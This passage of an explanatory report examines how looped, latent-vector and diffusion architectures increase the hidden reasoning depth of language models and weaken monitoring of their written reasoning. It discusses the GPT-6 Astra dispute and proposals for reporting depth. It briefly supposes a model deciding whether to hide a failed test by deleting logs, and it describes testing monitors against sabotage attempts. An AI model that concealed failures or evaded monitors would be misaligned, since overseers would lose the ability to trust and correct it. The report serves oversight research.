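*Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses the rule in the second row. If an earlier token stopped after five loops, a later token on its eighth loop reads the entry from the fifth. This saves memory on tokens that stop early, and it doesn't lengthen the chain because a loop never reads from a later one. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes the rule in the last row, under which later tokens always read the most recent state of each earlier token.

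It is uncertain whether any model does long calculations this way. Geiping and colleagues switched on slot sharing in Huginn without retraining it, and the model's score on a conversation benchmark stayed at about 5.7. This shows that the model still works with entries from later loops, but an ordinary conversation doesn't test whether it can build a long chain out of them. Nanbeige's developers found that sharing halved the cache but consistently reduced the benefit of looping, so they kept a separate set of entries for each pass.

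Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the final state of the previous token instead of from random numbers. With this change, Huginn needed one or two fewer loops on average before its prediction settled. The model had never trained this way, but it could apparently reuse some of its hidden work. An outsider would need to know a looped model's cache rule and starting state, as well as its number of loops, to judge how deep it can go.

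### Vectors in place of tokens

A developer can also have the model skip writing for part of an answer. Hao and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method called Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). In Zhu and colleagues' description, Coconut uses the model's top-layer vector as the next input, without first picking a token. The model can repeat this for several steps before returning to writing words. An ordinary transformer needs special training to accept its own top-layer vectors as input.

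If the model has *L* layers and takes *k* latent steps before it writes a token, the opaque stretch is (*k* + 1) × *L* layers long. For the 12-layer locker model, that is 48 layers with three latent steps and 1,212 with 100. The only limit on the total is the number of latent steps the developer allows.

A vector can hold much more information than a token, perhaps even several possible next steps at once. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, Coconut's vectors don't count as readable, even if someone later finds a way to decode them.

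After training, researchers can at least inspect the latent steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes a test of CODI, another method of latent reasoning, on problems where each value depends on the one before. The test applies the logit lens at each latent step and tracks when the correct intermediate value becomes visible. If the values appear one after another, the model is probably working through the problem in order. If the model commits to a value unusually early, it may have found a shortcut, though the written answer would look the same either way.

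### Vectors alongside tokens

Coconut's latent steps leave an obvious gap in the text. A design from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, leaves no gap, because the model writes a token at every step as usual. It also feeds the previous top-layer vector back into the bottom of the network. Their formula for the next input is

(*W*ᴴ*h*) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ*e*)

Here *h* is the top-layer vector, *e* is the vector for the token just written, and *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are learned weights. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. For example, if the first part is (4, −2, 6) and the second is (0.5, 1, 0), the input is (2, −2, 0). The token's vector controls how much of each number from the hidden state is kept.

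Wang and colleagues point out that the full-bandwidth version doesn't increase the total depth of generation. A standard model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens already runs up to *T* × *L* layers in sequence, but its computation has to pass through a token after every *L* layers. The full-bandwidth version adds a second path that bypasses the tokens, so opaque depth rises from *L* to *T* × *L*.

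The models have 24 layers and about a billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the median answer of a model using the feedback was 467 tokens long, which allows a hidden chain of about 11,200 layers. That corresponds to an NLS depth of roughly 830,000, almost 50 times the highest figure for open models that reason in writing. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by passing on the outputs of individual parts of the layers as well as the final vector.

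Wang and colleagues expected the extra channel to reduce the need for written steps, and they could test this well because the same trained model can run with the feedback on or off. Without examples in the prompt, the base model often wrote shorter solutions with the feedback on. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, it wrote more than 300 tokens of long division with the feedback off, but with the feedback on it wrote 0.274 almost immediately and gave the right answer, 4. The model may have done the division in its hidden state, or the hidden state may only have helped it choose a more direct solution.

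In the published length statistics, the average effect was small. The median answer fell from 486 tokens to 467 on MATH-500 but rose from 96 to 108 on one coding test. The shortening also weakened when the prompt contained worked examples and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The long division example no longer showed any difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training examples, which came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again. They suggest that training on the model's own answers might preserve the shorter style. If they are right, the amount of reasoning in the text depended partly on a habit that different training data could remove.

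Another of their experiments suggests that the models used little of the available depth. They recorded four answers averaging 420 tokens and tried to reconstruct the model's cached vectors without repeating every step in sequence. They ran the network over all the tokens at once, moved each top-layer vector one position to the right, and ran the network again. After three runs, the vectors were within about 1.2% of the originals, and the most likely next token matched in 99.88% of positions. A single run using the original hidden states also left errors of about 1%, so rounding differences probably account for most of the mismatch.

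In three runs, the feedback can carry information forward by only two tokens, and the longest hidden chain is 72 layers. If that is enough to recover almost everything, these answers can't have depended much on a hidden chain of 10,000 layers. But Wang and colleagues trained their models with only a few feedback steps at a time, which did little to encourage longer chains. A larger model, or one trained with reinforcement learning on long problems, might use the feedback differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor and suggest building monitors that read the hidden vectors.

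### Revising a whole block of text

Google's DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 passes. Between passes, it keeps a draft token for each position, along with an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "7" a probability of 40%, the draft token might be "8", but the average would combine the vectors for both in those proportions.

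The model's opaque depth depends on whether people can read what passes between revisions. Engels and colleagues calculate a bound 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can't read it, and 1.1 times if they can. The larger figure assumes all 48 passes, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which makes its opaque depth about a third as great, or roughly ten times that of Gemma 4. When the model finishes a block, it adds the block's tokens to the prompt and starts the next block afresh, so its opaque depth doesn't keep growing with the length of the answer as a full-bandwidth transformer's does.

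DiffusionGemma needs at most 48 passes in sequence to write 256 tokens, while an ordinary model needs 256. DiffusionGemma therefore has less room for serial reasoning overall, but more of that reasoning could take place between readable states.

To test whether the vectors contain important hidden information, Engels and colleagues removed most of their content. They kept only the information about the eight most likely tokens at each position, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, maths and science. Keeping only tokens with a probability of at least 3% worked equally well. The model therefore doesn't seem to need anything in the vectors beyond a short list of candidate tokens.

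They then examined those words on 800 real user requests. The tokens above the probability cutoff were mostly the final token for that position, a similar one, or a token that ended up nearby, so the vectors mostly contained guesses about the final text. The lists of eight contained many words with no clear meaning, probably because the model was often almost certain of its first choice and the other seven were arbitrary.

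Someone who reads every draft still can't tell why the model changed one. Later words can influence earlier ones, and Engels and colleagues found early evidence of reasoning that doesn't follow the order of the text. For example, a model could settle on an answer at the end of a block and then fill in the working above it. But monitors that read DiffusionGemma's outputs did about as well as monitors that read Gemma 4's. Engels and colleagues caution that this result depends on the design, since averaging over token vectors keeps the hidden information close to the vocabulary. A diffusion model that passed on unrestricted vectors might be much harder to read.

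### Trying to read the loops

Huginn has no such restriction on what passes between loops. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether it reasons step by step in its vectors. They told the model to give only the final answer to questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and ran it for 16 loops, or 68 layers. They decoded the vector after every layer with both the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which first runs the vector through Huginn's two closing layers.

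What they could read depended heavily on the layer and the lens. These were the top five tokens in two of their examples:

| Layer within the loop | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

With the coda lens, nearly all of the top tokens from the fourth layer were numbers. Someone who used only the logit lens would have concluded that the layer's output was meaningless. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because both the next loop and the closing layers have to use its output.

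Lu and colleagues next looked for intermediate results. If the model solves 2 * 3 + 1 step by step, it should find 6 before 7, so "6" should become likely in the vectors before "7". They selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the answer were both single digits. Both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked higher. In most cases the order briefly reversed around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was rechecking its answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, though their tools might have missed it.

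These questions are a weak test of serial reasoning. Huginn got only 19% of the full set right, so it wasn't good at the task to begin with. With such small numbers, it could also have learned some answers as whole patterns without calculating the intermediate result. A harder test on grade-school maths problems gives clearer evidence:

| Loops | Written steps? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 3.1% |
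| 8 | No | 4.5% |
| 32 | No | 4.9% |
| 256 | No | 4.6% |
| 64 | Yes | 24.9% |

Going from 32 loops to 256 adds almost 900 layers of computation but doesn't improve accuracy, whereas written steps multiplied the score by about five. Huginn's loops help it with each token, but they don't replace written reasoning. The decoders may have failed to find a hidden chain of thought because the model barely had one.

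Geiping and colleagues traced how the same model's vectors moved through space from loop to loop. For many tokens, the vector settled at a fixed point, so further loops changed nothing. For tokens that mattered to a calculation, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, it orbited. For a few tokens it drifted steadily in one direction, which the model might use to count its loops. The same patterns appeared when the vectors started from different random numbers, so they are a stable feature of the model. An overseer could use these patterns to guess where a model is doing something unusual, but not to tell what it is calculating.

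Hidden states can be much easier to decode when researchers know what to look for. Wang and colleagues gave their model a short program that listed a required count and a completed count, followed by many lines of irrelevant updates. When the model used feedback, a simple probe on the last token's input was 99.6% accurate at detecting whether the two counts matched. Without feedback, it did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues warn that this shows the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe also detects only whether the counts match, which the researchers had to choose to test in advance.

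### The case that loops could help

Looping could make a model easier to understand in some ways. Huginn has only eight distinct layers but runs through 132 by repeating some of them, so someone explaining its mechanism has eight sets of weights to study, compared with 132 in an ordinary model of the same depth. The table applies this to the 12-slip locker problem.

| Model | Distinct layers to explain | Longest opaque chain | Intermediate results in the text |
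|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ordinary layers | 48 | 48 | None |
| 12 layers, looped four times | 12 | 48 | None |
| 12 layers, with written steps | 12 | 12 | Three |

The looped model compares well with the deep one. Both do the same amount of computation without writing it out, but the looped model has a quarter as many layers to explain.

Shared weights may also make the intermediate states easier to decode. Each loop has to work with the previous loop's output, which encourages the model to keep information in the same form throughout. The cache experiments support this, since Huginn could use entries from later loops without retraining. Lu and colleagues' results also support it, despite their negative conclusion, because the readability of the vectors changed sharply from layer to layer but followed the same pattern in every loop. A researcher who finds the right lens for each of the four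 shared layers may be able to reuse it in every loop. In an ordinary deep model, the form could keep changing through to the last layer.

Ouro's training goes further, because it rewards the model for predicting the next token correctly after every pass. Researchers can therefore use the decoder from training to read the model's prediction after each of its four passes. Zhu and colleagues say that these intermediate states are better aligned with the final output than written reasoning is. The claim has some merit, since each pass works directly on the result of the last, whereas a model can write a paragraph of reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

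But every pass is trained to predict the next token, which may be very different from the intermediate steps of a calculation. In the locker problem, Ouro's training would push the first pass to guess the answer, 27, rather than output the intermediate result, 18. A model could meet that target with a series of improving guesses while keeping the actual lookups in parts of the vector that the decoder ignores, so even guesses that closely match the answer wouldn't show how the model computed it.

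Reusing weights also doesn't guarantee that every loop performs the same function. The same layers can behave differently when they receive different states, and a model that tracks the loop number could switch tasks partway through. Errors in an approximate account of the network would still build up over 48 layers, even if only 12 were distinct, whereas written tokens would interrupt the buildup after each pass.

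A shallow model that writes out its reasoning gets the same benefit from shared weights, and it also produces text. Looping is therefore a good argument against using many different layers, but a weaker one against the shallow model.

### Single words and connected text

Even a decoder that worked perfectly at every loop would usually give less information than written reasoning does. The logit lens, for example, only ranks single tokens. This may be enough for the lockers, because each intermediate result is one number and the reader already knows the rule that connects them. If the lens shows 18, then 5, then 84, it has recovered everything the shallow model would have written.

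Most reasoning is harder to read with the lens. Suppose it returns "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2" partway through a calculation. A reader can't tell which number is a product, which is the sum so far and which the model has already rejected. The sentence "2 times 3 is 6, and adding 1 gives 7" would make this clear. The problem is greater for plans and motives. If a model were deciding whether to hide a failed test, a decoder might return "test", "log" and "delete". Those words would fit either a plan to destroy evidence or a decision not to. The reader would have to work out who does what, under which conditions and why, all of which connected text states.

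This objection applies less to DiffusionGemma because its drafts cover 256 positions. Decoding a draft at any revision gives something close to a passage of text, with words in order and related to one another. This is probably a large part of why monitors did as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. A looped model's states also cover every position, but each state mostly concerns the next token, so together they may not contain a sentence to recover.

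Tools that describe vectors in whole sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, could narrow the gap. But their descriptions include false details, and the model's next pass doesn't receive them as input the way it receives written tokens. Engels and colleagues' test with eight candidate words comes closer to written reasoning in this respect than an ordinary decoder does, because the model had to continue with only the words that the researchers could see. Researchers could test looped and latent models similarly, by replacing each hidden state with its decoded version and checking whether the model still solves the problem, which would show that the decoded words contain what it needs. A collapse in accuracy would mean that the readout left out something important, even if it looked sensible.

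## What it costs to keep a model shallow

Written steps are easier to read than anything researchers can decode from vectors, but they take time, computation and memory. If a developer keeps a model shallow so that people can follow its reasoning, the model has to write more text and may also be less capable. The size of these disadvantages depends mostly on what else the shallow model needs to match the deep one.

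### The price of writing

Each written token takes a full forward pass, and the passes can't overlap because each one needs the token before it. A model reads a prompt much faster because it can process every position at once. This is probably one reason why companies charge more for output than for input. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists the price of its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Every written token also adds vectors to the key-value cache, which later passes have to read.

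Depth has a disadvantage too, because layers run one after another and a deeper model takes longer to process each token, both in training and in use. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, Arike points out that developers would therefore prefer the shallower of two ordinary models if nothing else differed.

A rough calculation shows how these costs compare. Suppose a deep model has 48 layers and writes 1,000 tokens, while a shallow model with 12 layers needs 4,000 tokens for the same problem, the same ratio as in the locker example. The calculation leaves out the prompt and the conversion between tokens and vectors, and it assumes the following:

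- A layer of width *d* has 12*d*² parameters and does two operations per parameter for each token. Attention adds 4*d* operations for every earlier token.
- Each stored number takes two bytes, and the cache keeps two vectors of length *d* per layer for each token.
- The model serves one user on a chip that reads 2 trillion bytes per second, and reading the weights and the cache takes up all the time.

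| | Deep | Shallow, same width | Shallow, same parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 12 | 12 |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Parameters in the layers | 9.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 9.7 billion |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Operations | 19.7 trillion | 20.9 trillion | 80.5 trillion |
| Cache at the end | 0.8 GB | 0.8 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Time | 9.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 40.2 seconds |

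If the shallow model can keep the same width as the deep one, writing out its reasoning takes only 6% more computation. Both models run through 48,000 layers in total, and the extra computation comes from attending to a longer text. This increase grows with the length of the text, so if the shallow model used 40,000 tokens and the deep model 10,000, the shallow model would do about 50% more computation.

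If the shallow model needs as many parameters as the deep one, each of its passes takes as much computation as a deep pass, so generating four times the text takes about four times the computation. Splitting the model across more chips would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the computation. A mixture-of-experts design would reduce it, because it can store many parameters and use only a few of them for each token.

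The four-to-one ratio also depends on the shallow model writing only what it needs. In the locker problem, it writes four bare numbers and runs through 48 layers, the same as the deep model. If it used ten tokens per result to explain where the number came from, it would run through 480 layers. Part of the computation therefore goes toward making the text readable, and a developer could cut that part without adding layers.

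### Does shape matter?

Early research on scaling suggested that the balance between depth and width hardly matters. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls predictably as parameters and training data increase. For a given number of parameters, trading layers for width had little effect within a wide range. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the estimate of how best to divide a training budget between parameters and data, and their formula has no separate term for depth either.

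But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens don't depend on a long chain of steps. A small effect on loss can therefore hide a large effect on reasoning, like the one Ye and colleagues found on their word problems.

Raschka describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, that measured memory and reasoning separately. Running a model's layers repeatedly, without adding parameters, barely changed how much it could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths problems. Adding distinct parameters increased how much it could memorise. A developer who replaced layers with width or experts might therefore preserve a model's knowledge but lose some of its reasoning ability, unless written steps made up for the loss.

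Which layers the developer removes also matters. Csordás and colleagues' skipping experiments suggest that later tokens depend mainly on the first half of a large model's layers. These experiments are only a rough guide to how much performance a shallower model would lose, because a model trained without the removed layers could learn to distribute its computation differently.

As developers have scaled up their models, they have increased width more than depth. Sheffield and colleagues' estimate of depth growth implies that an open model twice as deep as another tends to be about 2.8 times as wide. Developers presumably chose these shapes for efficiency, so until now they have had little reason to build very deep models anyway.

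### Looping at equal cost

Looping could change that because it adds depth without adding parameters, though the extra depth still requires computation. In Raschka's example, Nanbeige's model passes twice through 22 layers. It stores weights for only those 22 layers but needs about as much computation and cache as a model with 44 distinct layers. A comparison that matches only the number of stored parameters therefore lets the looped model use more computation than the model it is compared with.

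*SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, cites an experiment by Schwethelm and colleagues that removed this advantage. They held the computation per token fixed in ordinary dense models and found that running a block of layers *r* times was equivalent to about *r*^0.46 distinct blocks. Two runs were equivalent to 1.38 blocks and four runs to 1.89, so the looped models performed worse than those without loops. But fixing computation this way also left the looped models with fewer parameters, which may explain the result.

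*SMELT* avoided this problem by using mixture-of-experts models, which let it match looped and ordinary models on computation per token, total parameters and cache size. In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, a width of 1,280 and 192 experts per layer. The looped version runs its middle six layers twice, so each token goes through 18 layer passes. *SMELT* reduced the looped model's width to 1,056 to offset the six extra passes, and raised the number of experts per layer to 288 to replace the parameters this removed. Computation per token rose only from 1.33 to 1.37 billion operations. Changes to the attention heads kept the cache about the same size.

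Researchers trained models of four sizes, the largest with 54 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, and fitted a separate scaling curve to each design. They estimate that looping saves 6.8% to 18.0% of training computation at equal loss, so a developer who does not use looping would need about 7% to 22% more. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, that increase is equivalent to a delay of roughly two to six weeks.

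Looping may help more than the loss indicates. The looped models did better on benchmarks than expected from their loss, and they gained most on code, on longer texts and when the prompt contained more worked examples. The researchers also cite Saunshi and colleagues, who found that looped models had worse loss than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation but improved disproportionately on reasoning tasks. A developer who cares mainly about reasoning might therefore give up more by keeping a model shallow than the 7% to 22% figure indicates.

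These figures are much smaller than some in the press. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% in computing power, but doesn't name the studies. The SMELT estimate is better evidence about the design itself because the researchers matched the main resource requirements. However, it applies to models much smaller than the largest commercial ones, and the advantage grew with computation over the range the researchers fitted.

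The most efficient design tested was only moderately deeper than the ordinary one. Looping twice worked better than looping three or four times, and Gao and colleagues independently found two loops best in models with 6 and 20 billion parameters. The second loop also seemed to do similar work to the first. It used many of the same experts, attended to many of the same tokens, and changed the vectors in the same direction, but by a larger amount. The extra layers may therefore have strengthened an existing result more often than they added a new step of reasoning.

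Even a modest saving could matter in a competitive market. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep a model easy to monitor. Everyone might benefit if all developers accepted this tax, but any one of them might refuse for fear of falling behind.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

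OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. A few days earlier, The Information had reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. OpenAI has not officially confirmed this. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra loops. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely loops but credits most of its success to better training methods and data.

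Pachocki said publicly that the depth of Astra and OpenAI's other frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This could be true of a looped model, a model with more ordinary layers, or even one half as deep as GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so the comparison doesn't give an absolute figure. Pachocki also said that written reasoning was becoming harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

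OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model reads Astra's written reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or which steps it used to solve a maths problem. The second model did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. When the researchers compared longer passages of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, though some remained in two of the tests.

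OpenAI's explanation uses Korbak and colleagues' distinction between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its tendency to do so. Astra seems to have less of both. It can also complete many more tasks than earlier models when it can't write any reasoning. Either more depth or better use of the same depth could produce this result.

### The dispute over Astra

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent it might set. If a leading company loops its layers and suffers no consequences, others may do the same with more loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote before Pachocki's statement that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

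Arike also takes this concern seriously, but sees no reason to worry more about a looped model than an ordinary one of equal depth, and suspects that the looped model's shared weights might make it slightly easier to monitor. However, a developer can use little compute to train a looped model with few loops and then try running it with more, which isn't possible with an ordinary model. SMELT and Gao and colleagues both found two loops best for efficiency, which makes a race towards greater depth less likely for now. That could change if someone finds a way to make many loops worthwhile.

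Raschka replies to critics that more capable models write less regardless of architecture. Astra needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy, though it doesn't use fewer at every effort setting. Raschka thinks Astra probably needs fewer because it makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct, and notes that few people worried when Sol wrote less than the smaller Luna. This is a good argument against blaming looping for short reasoning, but it is less reassuring about monitoring, because a reader loses information when the text gets shorter, whatever the reason.

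Sheffield and colleagues think added depth may have contributed significantly to Astra's lower monitorability, though they acknowledge that the cause is unclear. They point out that comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the change from more recent models. If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4 and Astra's predecessor was two-thirds as deep as GPT-4, depth tripled from one model to the next. They expect ordinary models to take more than five years to deepen that much.

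The public evidence fits several explanations:

| Possible cause | Why the reasoning would get harder to monitor | Evidence in Astra's case |
|---|---|---|
| More depth | More steps fit into each pass, so fewer need writing | Reports of looping, but no published depth |
| Greater ability | The model makes fewer mistakes to write about and correct | Same accuracy as Sol with fewer tokens |
| Different training | The model learns to do more in its existing layers or to write less | Its control over its own reasoning increased during reinforcement learning |

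OpenAI has ruled out only part of the first explanation. It is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater ability to control its written reasoning, but it makes no similar statement about the length of that reasoning, which accounts for most of the drop in monitorability. It does report that control over reasoning rose along with the ability to work without writing, so the two may share a cause.

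Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in ability and training, and perhaps in depth, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of depth. OpenAI could learn more by training two versions with the same data and methods but different depths. If Astra's loops are adjustable, OpenAI could also run the same trained model with different numbers of loops and measure how much it writes at each setting. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they switched the feedback in their full-bandwidth transformer on and off.

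OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend, but the cause remains unclear. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture, but none seem to have become widely known by early December 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional projects, with 22% fewer output tokens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitoring the new model's written reasoning was less effective in some tests. Each of the three explanations would predict these results.

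### Should developers report depth?

The dispute would be easier to settle if outsiders knew how deep these models are. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish the approximate opaque serial depth of their advanced models. It covers any general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would report the depths of the deepest and typical models in regular use. They would also apply the same method to open models so that people could compare the figures.

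An outside organisation would check the reports, but it might not need to see the designs. Redwood suggests that interviews with employees could be enough if they could also report false statements directly to the checker. Companies would separately publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning and, perhaps every six months, evidence about how well people can monitor their models.

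Ryan Greenblatt would not be satisfied with a single figure for the current setting, because he worries that a company could later increase the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum depth in use the most important figure, but they suggest that the greatest depth at which a model would still work well could also be informative. That second figure would show whether a model that now runs two loops could work well with 20.

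Developers could add a depth figure to their system cards or to their evaluation reports for regulators. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asked developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must also give regulators a report on each model's evaluations by the time the model goes on sale.

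One objection to reporting depth is that even a single number reveals something about a secret design. Redwood admits that its proposal would require companies to share some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. Reporting depth as a multiple of an open model's would limit what competitors learn, since different combinations of layers, width and loops can produce the same figure.

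A more serious objection is that depth may be the wrong thing to measure. If Pachocki is right that training is making written reasoning less useful, depth could stay constant while monitorability keeps falling. Redwood therefore suggests also tracking how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, relative to its overall ability. That is closer to what people want to know, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the result depends on how much researchers train the model for the test. The model may not show all it can do if they train it too little, and it may gain new abilities if they train it too much. Researchers also can't run the test until the model exists, whereas a developer can calculate depth from a plan.

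*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion, takes this objection further. Its opening post proposes judging finished models by test results, whatever their architecture. Companies would agree to use a model internally only if a monitor could catch it attempting difficult sabotage in tests. The monitor could read the model's text, its vectors or both. A company could therefore pass with a deep model if it had excellent interpretability tools, while a shallow model with unreadable text could fail.

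One reply in the discussion argues that such a rule would come too late. By the time anyone could run the tests, the company would have spent heavily on the model and would want to believe it had passed. Changing the architecture would mean retraining the model. The tests would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to include, while written reasoning sometimes reveals problems nobody was looking for.

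The reply's author would prefer to combine limits on architecture with published monitorability results, without setting a pass mark that companies would have reason to game. Another commenter responds that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a design once the evidence of harm is clear. A later commenter answers that this evidence might come too late, because a new architecture might do little harm at first but speed up the growth of hidden reasoning. Suppose each generation of models can normally do 20% more reasoning without writing it out, and a new design raises this to 40%. After one generation, the new design is only 17% ahead, which a noisy test could miss. After four generations, it is 85% ahead, and the company may have built all its systems around it. The commenter therefore wants to settle the matter before companies invest heavily in such designs.
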